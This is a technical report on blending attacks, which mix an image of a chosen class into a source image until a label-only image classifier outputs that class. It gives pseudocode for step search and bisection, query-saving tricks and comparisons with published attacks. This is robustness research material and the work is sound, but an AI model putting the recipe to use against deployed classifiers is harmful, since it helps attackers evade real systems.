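# Interpolation-based targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

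## What a targeted attack is and where the blending attack comes from

An interpolation-based targeted attack, or blending attack for short, is a simple way to make an image classifier give a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and mixes in a second picture that the classifier already assigns to the wanted class. The attacker increases the second picture's share until the label changes to that class. The method falls under evasion attacks in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, because the attacker changes only the input and not the trained classifier.

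### Pictures, labels and perturbations

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) represent a grey picture of h × w pixels as a vector of hw intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so its vector has 3hw numbers, which is 12,288 for a 64 × 64 picture and 268,203 for a 299 × 299 one.

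The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, from this vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits for cat, dog and fish are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the largest probability, here cat, which omits most of the information in the probabilities, since an image is labeled "cat" whether its cat probability is 0.67 or 0.99. The label changes only where another class overtakes the leading one, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary.

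An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also give a stricter definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), under which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most a small number ε, the distance limit. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation.

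This report uses two measures of a perturbation's size. The L2 distance is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any single value. If an attacker changes a three-pixel grey image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the perturbation is (0.1, 0, −0.2). Its L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.224, and its L∞ distance is 0.2. Changing all three pixels by 0.13 instead would give nearly the same L2 distance, 0.225, but an L∞ distance of only 0.13.

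The L∞ and L2 distances can differ greatly when a picture has thousands of pixels. Changing each of the 12,288 values in a small colour picture by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 1.1. L2 distances for pictures of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and some papers report the squared distance divided by the number of values instead.

Without the limit ε, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because anyone who wanted the label "fish" could submit a photograph of a fish. Carlini and Athalye's group therefore exclude perturbations large enough to change what the picture shows, and assume that small ones do not. The choice of limit is largely a convention. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an L∞ limit of 16 on the usual 0-to-255 scale for most of their experiments, because people see such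 a change as slight noise if they notice it at all. Other work allows limits more than twice as large.

Whether the blending attack succeeds depends almost entirely on the distance limit, ε. An attacker who keeps mixing eventually produces the second picture, which already has the target label, so the attack can always reach that label if it is allowed to move far enough from the original. Some evaluations fix ε and count successes. Others set no limit and report the mean or median distance of the best result, as the competition that supplied the blending attack did.

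### Any wrong label, or one in particular

A targeted attack must make the classifier output a specific wrong label, the target class t, which the attacker chooses in advance, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for that competition, illustrates a targeted attack with a $10 cheque that a machine reads as one for $1,000,000, and an untargeted attack with a STOP sign that a machine fails to recognise.

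If a classifier has only two classes, such as malicious and harmless software, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because the only wrong label is also the target. The difference grows with the number of classes. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the nearest image with the label t can never be closer than the nearest image with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient way of running a targeted attack against every class and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that means keeping the best of 999 attempts, while a targeted attacker has only one.

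Many of those 999 classes are also very similar to the correct one, so an untargeted attack can succeed without helping an attacker who needs a specific, unrelated label such as "airplane". Kurakin and colleagues complained that untargeted methods on ImageNet tend to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they devised a targeted method. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) later measured this tendency in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* by making adversarial images with one network and testing them on others. In 71% of the successful cases, the new label was among the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the unaltered picture. About 84% of the images of dogs or their relatives were classified as another of ImageNet's 130 canine classes.

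Measured distances also show that some target classes are harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with full knowledge of its workings. Their mean L2 distance was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a target class drawn at random, and 2.22 for the least likely class. The attack succeeded every time in all three settings, so the harder goals required larger changes to the image but did not lower the success rate. The choice of target class can change the distance about as much as the choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack, so a figure for "targeted" attacks means little without knowing how the experimenters picked the targets.

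### What the attacker can see

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by the information they use. The best-informed attacker has white-box access, which means they have the network and can compute gradients. These gradients show the direction to change each pixel value to favour the target class. An attacker who sees only the scores or probabilities can still estimate those directions by changing the image slightly and measuring how those values change. A third kind of attacker trains their own classifier, called a surrogate model, attacks it using gradients, and hopes that the result also works on the original classifier.

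The last kind sees only the top label, a setting that papers call "label-only", "hard-label" or "decision-based". *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also considers an intermediate case, where the classifier returns its k highest-ranked labels in order, without scores, and counts k = 1 as the strictest version. Under NIST's broader terms, an attacker has black-box access if they can submit inputs and read labels or confidences but know nothing else about the system.

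Label-only access is the most realistic assumption for many deployed systems, which report only a decision. Label-only attacks need many queries, or images submitted to the system, because each query returns one label and almost every small change to the image leaves that label the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge compared their label-only method, the Boundary Attack, with gradient methods on the network ResNet-50. DeepFool, a fast gradient method, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions when it ran until it could improve no further.

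Fixing the target class also seems to increase the distance an attack needs by a larger factor when the attacker sees less of the model. Brendel and colleagues compare median squared distances on the ImageNet network VGG-19. For Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, the targeted figure was ten times the untargeted one. For the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label, it was 34 times. In terms of distance, those are factors of about 3 and nearly 6. These figures come from one network and 250 images, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The gap narrows with more queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which presents a label-only method that needs fewer queries, reports median L2 distances on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They were 0.56 untargeted and 2.53 targeted after 1,000 queries, and 0.13 and 0.21 after 20,000.

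If the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the original image, the attack has to start elsewhere. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The attacker tries random noise or other pictures until one gets a wrong label, searches the straight line between it and the clean image for a point close to the decision boundary, and then tries to shrink the perturbation. Almost any noise works for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack needs a starting point with the label t. The obvious choice is a real picture of that class, which is how the targeted Boundary Attack begins.

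Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a picture helps in *GuidedRay*. They took 5,000 correctly labelled images from each of three datasets and paired each image with a random target class t and a second picture. They kept only whether each value in the second picture was higher or lower than in the first. Then they pushed all values of the first picture in those directions by the same growing amount, and checked at 200 points whether the label had become t.

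| Dataset | Classes | Second picture from another class | Second picture from the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

The fall in the success rate from row to row reflects more than the number of classes, since ImageNet's pictures are also larger and Yuan and colleagues used a different network for them. The comparison within each row is fair. On ImageNet, using a picture of the target class raised the rate almost twentyfold, but nine in ten attempts still failed because the method discards how much the two pictures differ at each point. A true blend keeps those amounts and moves straight to the second picture, so it always reaches the target class.

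The blending attack is therefore a label-only method, but it also requires a picture that the classifier already labels t. Such a picture is usually easy to get. An attacker who wants the label "dalmatian" can find a photograph of a dalmatian and check its label with one query. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's training data or a surrogate model.

### A baseline for a competition

The attack got its name from the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) that pitted attacks against defended classifiers. Attackers could see only a classifier's final decision. The organisers argued that gradients and confidence scores are easy to disguise and that real systems such as autonomous cars do not expose them.

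Competitions of this kind usually supply baselines, simple methods that entrants can study and should be able to beat. The 2018 proposal listed four planned baselines for the targeted task: "a simple interpolation-based attack", the Pointwise attack, the Boundary Attack and an attack through a surrogate model. The interpolation attack, or blending, was the targeted counterpart of the simplest untargeted baselines, which added random noise. Random noise may produce some wrong label but is unlikely to produce a chosen one.

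The proposal does not explain the phrase. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a chapter the organisers wrote with the winning teams after the event, explains in parentheses that the attack blends an image from the target class into the original until the classifier's decision changes. By then the list of targeted baselines had shrunk to three and no longer included the surrogate attack.

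The organisers presented the method as a starting kit and did not claim it was new. A year before the challenge, three of them had mentioned naive label-only attacks that search along a line in a random direction from the original image, but dismissed them because their perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of better methods. The blending attack is the same kind of line search, except that it moves toward an image of the target class.

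### Notation, and two confusing words

Write x_s for the source image, the picture under attack, and x_t for the target image, the real picture that already has the label t. The blend weight λ is the share of the target image in the mixture:

x(λ) = (1 − λ)x_s + λx_t

The blend (1 − λ)x_s + λx_t is the source image x_s at λ = 0 and the target image x_t at λ = 1. For example, if x_s = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x_t = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), a blend weight of λ = 0.25 gives (0.35, 0.4, 0.75). The crossing point, λ*, is the weight at which the classifier's label changes to the target class t.

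Research papers differ in which picture they call the "source" and which the "target". *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the words the opposite way from this report. Its "target-image" is the cat under attack, and its "source-image" is the fish whose label the cat should receive, because it treats the attack as starting from the fish and moving as close as possible to the cat. The Boundary Attack paper also calls the original picture the "target image", and *PopSkipJump* (2021), on attacks against classifiers whose answers vary at random, calls it the target. One sentence in *HopSkipJumpAttack* has the untargeted attack start from a picture of the target class and the targeted attack from misclassified noise, which is almost certainly backwards.

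In image processing, "interpolation" usually refers to resizing, where software fills in the new pixels of an enlarged picture by averaging their neighbours. Li and colleagues use bilinear interpolation in this sense, to stretch a small random pattern to the size of the full image. The blending attack instead computes each value in the mixture as a weighted average of the values at the same position in x_s and x_t, without using neighbouring pixels.

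## The blending algorithm step by step

Every blend x(λ) lies on the straight line between the source image x_s and the target image x_t, so the attacker only has to choose the blend weight λ. The attacker can search for a small λ at which the classifier outputs t, either in small equal steps or by repeated halving.

### Equal steps and bisection

A step search starts at the source image and raises λ by a fixed amount h until the label is t:

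```
STEP SEARCH (x_s, x_t, t, h)
    λ ← 0
    repeat
        λ ← min(λ + h, 1)
        x ← (1 − λ)·x_s + λ·x_t
    until classifier(x) = t
    return x
```

The loop must run until the classifier returns the label t, not just until the label changes, because some blends get a third label that belongs to neither picture. The search takes at most about 1/h queries and overshoots the crossing point by less than h.

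Bisection keeps two blend weights: "low", where the label is not t, and "high", where it is. Each query tests the midpoint, which then replaces one of the two:

```
BISECTION (x_s, x_t, t, k)
    low ← 0,  high ← 1
    repeat k times
        mid ← (low + high) / 2
        x ← (1 − mid)·x_s + mid·x_t
        if classifier(x) = t then high ← mid
        else low ← mid
    return (1 − high)·x_s + high·x_t
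```

The procedure returns the blend at "high" rather than the last midpoint, which may not have the label t. *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) uses the same blending formula and also finds the weight by bisection, but it uses the blend only to choose the direction of the first step in an attack that uses a surrogate model's gradients.

The gap between "low" and "high" halves with every query, so k queries locate a crossing to within 2^−k. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A step search of the same precision needs h = 0.001 and up to 1,000 queries, which was the allowance per image in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

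Suppose two images are 100 apart in L2 distance and the classifier labels their blend t when λ is at least λ* = 0.46. Bisection first tests 0.5 and gets t, so "high" falls to 0.5. The next three blends, at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, are not labelled t, so "low" rises to 0.4375. The fifth query, at 0.46875, returns t. The perturbation is now 46.9, and more queries bring it closer to 46.

| Search | Queries | Blend weight found | L2 perturbation |
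|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 46 | 0.46 | 46 |
| Steps of 0.001 | 460 | 0.46 | 46 |
| Bisection, 5 halvings | 5 | 0.4688 | 46.9 |
| Bisection, 10 halvings | 10 | 0.4609 | 46.1 |

Five halvings already come within one unit of the best result in this example, so the attacker gains little from further precision.

### Why the attack always reaches the label

For any classifier and source image, both searches end with an image that the classifier labels t, because the blend at λ = 1 is the target image.

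This guarantee depends on having a real picture at the end of the line. One team in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, JeromeR, instead searched along directions computed from surrogate models, which did not lead to any particular picture. According to the team's account in Brendel and colleagues' report on the challenge, it started with a small perturbation, enlarged it exponentially until the label changed, and then refined the result by bisection. In targeted attacks this search often found nothing, so whenever it failed, the final entry returned a training image of the target class, which is also the blending attack's result at λ = 1.

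The fallback secured the right label but may not have improved the team's score. The challenge scored an attack that found nothing as if it had returned a uniform mid-grey image, which is usually closer to a given photograph than an unrelated photograph is.

Since the label is guaranteed, the size of the perturbation is the only real measure of the attack. It follows directly from the formula for the blend:

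x(λ) − x_s = (1 − λ)x_s + λx_t − x_s = λ(x_t − x_s)

The perturbation is the difference between the two images multiplied by λ. If the distance between the images is d, the perturbation at the crossing point has size λ*d, whether distance is measured in L2 or L∞.

With a distance limit ε, the attack succeeds if some blend with λ ≤ ε/d has the label t. An attacker can often use a single query at λ = ε/d to check whether a picture is good enough. For the pictures 100 apart, a limit of 12 would require the label t at some λ ≤ 0.12, far below the crossing at 0.46.

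### Bisection finds a crossing, but not always the nearest one

The classifier's answer at "low" always differs from its answer at "high", so there is always a crossing between them for bisection to find. If the line enters the target class, leaves it and enters it again, the positions of the midpoints determine which crossing bisection finds.

Suppose that the label in the example is also t between λ = 0.28 and λ = 0.36. Bisection still tests 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, gets the same three results, and ends near 0.46. None of its midpoints falls between 0.28 and 0.36, so it returns a perturbation of 46 although one of 28 exists. A step search with h = 0.01 would stop at 0.28, but a step search can also miss an interval narrower than h.

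Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, combine the two searches. They define g(θ) as the distance from the source image to the nearest point with the target label in the direction θ. To compute g(θ) for a new direction, they take equal steps until the label changes, then bisect only the last step. They observe that the number of steps is bounded if the direction points at a real image of another class.

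In the example with the extra stretch, steps of 0.05 reach the label t at the sixth query, at λ = 0.30. Four halvings between 0.25 and 0.30 then give λ = 0.28125. The combined search thus finds a perturbation of 28.1 in ten queries, while plain bisection finds one of 46.1 in the same number. Without the extra stretch, the combined search would need 14 queries to get close to 46, so checking for such stretches adds few queries.

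Papers often blur this distinction. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) defines its starting point as the blend with the smallest perturbation on the line. Plain bisection finds that point only if the line enters the target class once.

Bisection also relies on consistent answers. If a randomized classifier gives one wrong answer, the search discards the half that contains the crossing and never returns to it. The challenge's rules prevented this by requiring every classifier to always give the same answer for the same image.

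### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Common image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but blended values are rarely whole numbers. A source value of 51 and a target value of 204 give 121.38 at λ = 0.46, which the file stores as 121.

Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. The errors behave much like random noise with a typical size of 0.29 levels. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so the errors add up to an L2 distance of about 0.44. This noise is almost perpendicular to the line, so it increases a perturbation of size 46 only to about √(46² + 0.44²) ≈ 46.002.

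The label is more sensitive to rounding. After ten halvings, the blend in the example lies only 0.09 beyond the crossing, so rounding can push it back out of the target class. Rounding every blend before submitting it prevents this, because the classifier then labels the same image that the attacker keeps.

Rounding also limits how many halvings are useful. If a pixel's two values differ by D levels, its rounded value changes at the weights 1/(2D), 3/(2D), 5/(2D) and so on. D is at most 255, so any two different weights where a pixel changes are at least 1/(2 × 255 × 254), or 1/129,540, apart. After 17 halvings, the gap between "low" and "high" is 1/131,072, so it can contain only one such weight. Every further midpoint then rounds to a picture whose label the attacker already knows.

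### Which target image to use

The attacker can choose among many pictures of the target class, and the choice affects the result much more than the last few halvings do. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice in this family of attacks as bisection towards a randomly chosen picture of the target class. This needs only one picture, but the result depends on which one is drawn.

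The attacker can find the dataset picture closest to the source image offline, without any queries, but that picture may not give the smallest perturbation. The perturbation is λ*d, so it depends on λ as well as distance. Suppose that picture A lies 80 from the source image and crosses at 0.7, while picture B lies 100 away and crosses at 0.46. A gives a perturbation of 56 and B gives 46. A would need to cross below 0.575 to give a smaller perturbation than B.

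Nearby pictures might cross late because being close to the source image doesn't make a picture a strong example of its class. A picture can be close because it has a similar background or little contrast. If the classifier only barely assigns it the label t, mixing in a little of the source image may be enough to remove that label. Distance is still a useful guide because it sets an upper limit on the perturbation, but finding λ* requires queries.

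The attacker can also try K pictures and keep the best result. *Sign-OPT* (2019), an early *black-box* attack, similarly computes its first targeted direction from 100 training pictures of the target class. However, running a full bisection for every picture takes many queries. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* about using bisection to measure the distance to the boundary along a direction.

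### Testing a new candidate with one query

Most candidates do not deserve a full bisection. Let P be the smallest perturbation found so far, and let d′ be the distance from the source image to a new candidate. A blend with weight λ has a perturbation of λd′, so the weight

μ = P/d′

gives a perturbation of exactly P. The attacker submits this one blend. If its label is t, the line must enter the target class at or before μ, and the candidate is at least as good as the best so far. The attacker then bisects between 0 and μ to find out how much better it is. If the label is not t, the attacker drops the candidate.

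With P = 46 and a candidate 92 away, μ is 0.5, so a single query at the halfway blend determines whether the candidate is accepted. The test never accepts a worse candidate, but it can reject a better one if the line enters the target class and leaves it again before μ. If the candidate is closer to the source image than P, μ exceeds 1 and the test point lies beyond the candidate. The attacker should then use λ = 1, since the candidate is an improvement if it has the label t.

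Reza and colleagues use this test to choose the starting point for CGBA, a label-only attack that then shrinks the perturbation along curved paths. They took their images from ImageNet's validation set and resized them to 224 × 224. With one random target image, the first boundary point was at an L2 distance of about 85 from the source image, and finding it took about 20 queries. Using 50 target images reduced the distance by more than 30 but took about 110 more queries.

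The 49 extra candidates add few queries because each takes one query to test, and only those that beat every earlier candidate need a bisection. If the candidates come in random order, the second has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of extra bisections is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50, or about 3.5. At 20 queries each, they add about 70 queries to the 49 tests, for a total of about 119, close to the reported 110. Bisecting every extra candidate would have taken 980 queries.

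A saving of 30 is large compared with what refinement achieves at this stage. CGBA-H, the CGBA variant for chosen labels, still had a median distance of 56 after 1,000 queries on ResNet-50 when it started from one random picture. Using fifty pictures and about 130 queries gives roughly the same distance without refinement. Both CGBA variants also improved faster from the better starting point, even when Reza and colleagues counted the extra queries.

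The starting distance of 85 does not seem specific to their experiment. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, ran four earlier attacks on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images. After 100 queries against ResNet-50, the median distances were between 80 and 93.

The starting picture matters so much that a comparison between two attacks is fair only if both start from the same one. Reza and colleagues gave every method the same single random start in their main experiments, and *Sign-OPT* used the same initial direction for all the attacks it compared.

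Extra target pictures also helped GuidedRay, an attack by Yuan and colleagues that keeps only the signs of the differences between two pictures. On ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 0.2 and 5,000 queries, it succeeded in 40% of cases with one target picture, 58% with three, 71% with ten and 77% with thirty, so most of the gain came from the first ten. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 81% with one picture to 91% with ten.

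GuidedRay also tests each candidate with one query, but to check whether its direction reaches the target class at all, since it may not. The test point is as far from the source image as the candidate is. GuidedRay accepts the first direction that passes and does not look for the shortest, so its results reflect the value of having alternatives more than that of picking the best.

Yuan and colleagues also make new candidates from a single picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. A blending attacker with only one target picture could do the same. The altered picture does not need the label t for the one-query test, because any blend at distance P with that label is a valid result.

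### Related tools in Foolbox

Foolbox, a Python library of adversarial attacks, contains most of the parts needed for a blending attack, but its list of attacks includes none that blends in a picture of a chosen class. DatasetAttack is the closest to the λ = 1 end of the line. The user supplies pictures through feed(), and the attack draws from them at random until it has an adversarial example for every input. It uses the pictures without blending, so the perturbation is the full distance between the input and the drawn picture. If the pictures came evenly from all of ImageNet's classes, only about one draw in 1,000 would match a chosen label.

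LinearSearchBlendedUniformNoiseAttack blends the original image with random noise instead of a target image. By default, it allows up to 1,000 random directions and 1,000 blending steps. The attack suits untargeted use because noise rarely produces a chosen label.

Two other Foolbox attacks reduce a picture's contrast, which by default means blending it with uniform mid-grey. They use the two searches described above, one with 1,000 equal steps and a precision of 0.001, and the other with 15 halvings and a precision of about 0.00003.

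In Foolbox's version of the Boundary Attack, users can supply their own starting pictures through the starting_points setting. If they don't, the library runs another attack to find a starting point, by default one that blends the source image with uniform noise. To target label t, users should therefore supply pictures that the classifier already labels t, or blends of such pictures with the source image.

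## Why the straight line gives a large perturbation

The blending attack's perturbation has size λ*d, where d is the distance between the source and target images. A much smaller perturbation can usually produce the same label. Both sizes have exact formulas for a linear classifier with two classes, which makes them easy to compare.

### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Its score for a picture x is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. Suppose that a positive score means the target class t and a negative score means the class of the source image. The source margin m_s is how far the source image's score lies below zero, and the target margin m_t is how far the target image's score lies above it:

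m_s = −(w·x_s + b),  m_t = w·x_t + b

The score of a blend is a weighted average of the two pictures' scores:

w·x(λ) + b = −(1 − λ)m_s + λm_t = −m_s + λ(m_s + m_t)

The score reaches zero at the crossing point:

λ* = m_s/(m_s + m_t)

If the source and target images lie equally deep inside their classes, the label changes halfway along the line between them. It changes earlier if the target image lies deeper than the source image.

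Any perturbation δ must raise the score by m_s, so w·δ = m_s. This product equals ‖w‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ, where ‖ ‖ means Euclidean length. A cosine is at most 1, so δ must be at least m_s/‖w‖ long. The shortest perturbation has exactly this length and points along w.

The blend's perturbation points along x_t − x_s instead. If θ is the angle between w and x_t − x_s, then m_s + m_t = w·(x_t − x_s) = ‖w‖d cos θ, and therefore

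λ*d = m_s d/(m_s + m_t) = m_s/(‖w‖ cos θ)

The blend's perturbation is longer than the shortest one by a factor of 1/cos θ.

For the three-pixel pictures used earlier, x_s = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x_t = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), a classifier with w = (2, −2, 1) and b = −0.65 gives scores of −0.35 and 1.05, so λ* = 0.35/1.40 = 0.25. The pictures are 0.938 apart, so the straight line gives a perturbation of 0.25 × 0.938 ≈ 0.235. The weights have length 3, so the shortest perturbation is 0.35/3 ≈ 0.117, about half as long. This ratio matches the formula, since cos θ = 1.4/(3 × 0.938) ≈ 0.50.

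The blend darkens the third pixel by 0.15 because the target image is darker there, but the classifier's weight on that pixel means that darkening it lowers the target class's score. The shortest perturbation, (0.078, −0.078, 0.039), brightens the pixel.

If we add 97 pixels that the classifier ignores, and the two pictures differ by 0.4 at each of them, the margins and the crossing point stay the same. But the distance between the pictures rises to 4.05, and the length of the blend's perturbation rises to 1.01. The shortest perturbation doesn't change the ignored pixels, so its length is still 0.117. The blend's perturbation is now 8.7 times as long as necessary.

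For deep networks, the formula is only an approximation because it treats the boundary as a flat surface through the crossing point. The real boundary curves, and may bend towards the source image or away from it. Liu and colleagues, whose label-only attack starts from a blend, warn that the source and target images can be too far apart to treat the boundary between them as flat.

### Why cos θ is small for photographs

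Photographs resemble the example with the ignored pixels. Pictures of a school bus and a sunflower differ in background, lighting and framing at almost every pixel, and most of these differences barely affect the classifier's scores. These differences increase d without increasing w·(x_t − x_s), which makes cos θ smaller.

An artificial dataset shows the opposite extreme, where a blend's perturbation is nearly as short as possible. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier on 100 × 100 pictures. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Two pictures from opposite classes differ by 1 at each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, and by a mean square of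 1/6 on the left. This gives cos θ ≈ √(5,000/5,833) ≈ 0.93, so a blend's perturbation is only about 8% longer than the shortest one. Both perturbations turn the right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes.

In real datasets, class seems to account for little of the distance between pictures. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average L∞ distance from a CIFAR-10 test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label was 0.479. When the labels were assigned at random, so that the nearest picture could also come from the same true class, the average was almost the same, at 0.475. L∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so this is weaker evidence about L2.

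The classifier's weights can also make cos θ small. Training may give large weights to patterns that hardly vary between real pictures. Tanay and Griffin show that a linear boundary can tilt steeply along such a pattern while the classifier's labels stay almost the same. In one of their examples, the variance along the pattern is a millionth of the variance in the other relevant direction, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the rest of the weights point along the line between the two classes' average pictures, this tilt raises 1/cos θ for that line from 1.01 to 6.4. An attacker who knows the weights can change a picture directly along the pattern, but blending two real pictures produces little change along it because they hardly differ in that direction.

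Ordinary deep networks seem to rely on such patterns. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe how changing the pixels to raise a target class's score generally produces a grainy version of the original picture in an ordinary network, but something that resembles the target class in an adversarially trained one.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks so that their gradients pointed from each picture towards a representative of the target class, which is the blending direction. Under L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. Networks trained towards one fixed picture per class, or towards the class average, classified about 47% correctly, but their accuracy on unaltered pictures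 was about 80%, compared with 94% for the ordinary network. This is indirect evidence about the angle, but it fits the linear formula, which implies that an attacker gains less by leaving the straight line when the gradient points along it.

### Compared with random noise

A blend still needs a much smaller perturbation than random noise does. If a picture has n values, the cosine between w and a random direction has a mean square of 1/n, so its typical size is 1/√n. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, n is 150,528 and the typical size is about 1/388, so random noise must be roughly 388 times as long as the shortest perturbation.

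Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this scaling into a theorem. Let r be the length of the shortest perturbation that produces any wrong label. Let r_m be the length of the shortest one that an attacker can build by combining m random directions. For a linear classifier with L classes,

√ζ₁ · √(n/m) · r ≤ r_m ≤ √ζ₂ · √(n/m) · r

with a probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and on the chosen δ. Random noise is the case m = 1, which gives the factor √n.

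The bounds are tight when m is large and very loose when m = 1. At δ = 0.05, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. For a single random direction and two classes at the same δ, the length is between 0.31√n and 33√n times r with a probability of at least 70%.

For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem also requires the boundary between the source class and each nearby class to be smooth and bend very little. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For a single random direction in a 224 × 224 picture, with δ = 0.05, the ball's radius must be about 800 million times the distance to the boundary, so the boundary must be practically flat.

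The scaling is more accurate in experiments than such a strict condition suggests. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image networks, combining m random directions, with m between n/100 and n. The average perturbation length stayed within 10% of the prediction, √(n/m) times the length of the shortest perturbation. These tests support the formula more directly for large m than for a single direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and rounding errors.

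Published distances roughly indicate where a blend falls between random noise and the best direction. After 100 queries, the attacks that Swaminathan and Akgün compared on ResNet-50 were still at median distances of 80 to 93. Methods that find better directions reached about 4 on the same pairs after 20,000 queries, so the starting perturbations were at least 20 times as long as necessary.

Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack suggests an even larger factor. Its mean distance for random target classes was 0.96 on 299 × 299 images, which corresponds to about 0.7 at 224 × 224. Reza and colleagues measured a starting distance of 85, about 120 times as large, although the two experiments used different networks.

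If the boundary were flat, factors of 20 to 120 would put the blending direction about 87° to 89.5° from the best one, or almost perpendicular to it. The blending direction is still several times better than a random direction, which needs a factor of about 388. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, a blend with a factor of 100 does about as well as the best combination of 15 random directions.

### How much blending the usual limits allow

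Suppose that the pixel values of two unrelated pictures are independent, with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale. The squared difference at each position then averages 2 × 0.27² ≈ 0.146. Adding this up over all 150,528 values gives a typical distance of

d ≈ √(2 × 0.27² × 150,528) ≈ 148

Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which makes the distance vary more between pairs but leaves the mean squared distance unchanged.

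The distances between nine pairs of photographs in Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this estimate. Each pair combines a school bus with a French loaf, a golden retriever or a sunflower, and the distances range from 0.122 to 0.211. If these are mean squared differences, the measure used elsewhere in the paper, they correspond to L2 distances of 136 to 178 at 224 × 224. The most distant picture, a golden retriever, led to the smallest of the nine final perturbations after about 100,000 queries, so a distant picture can still be a good starting point for refinement.

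The limits in common use are far smaller than 148. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, sets L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also ranks CIFAR classifiers at an L2 limit of 0.5, but has no L2 ranking for ImageNet.

The same change at every pixel gives an L2 distance proportional to the picture's side length, so an L2 limit of 0.5 on a 32 × 32 picture corresponds to 3.5 on a 224 × 224 one. Tanay and Griffin's results roughly follow this rule. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbation that changed 99% of the labels grew from 4.6 to 31, compared with 33 under exact scaling.

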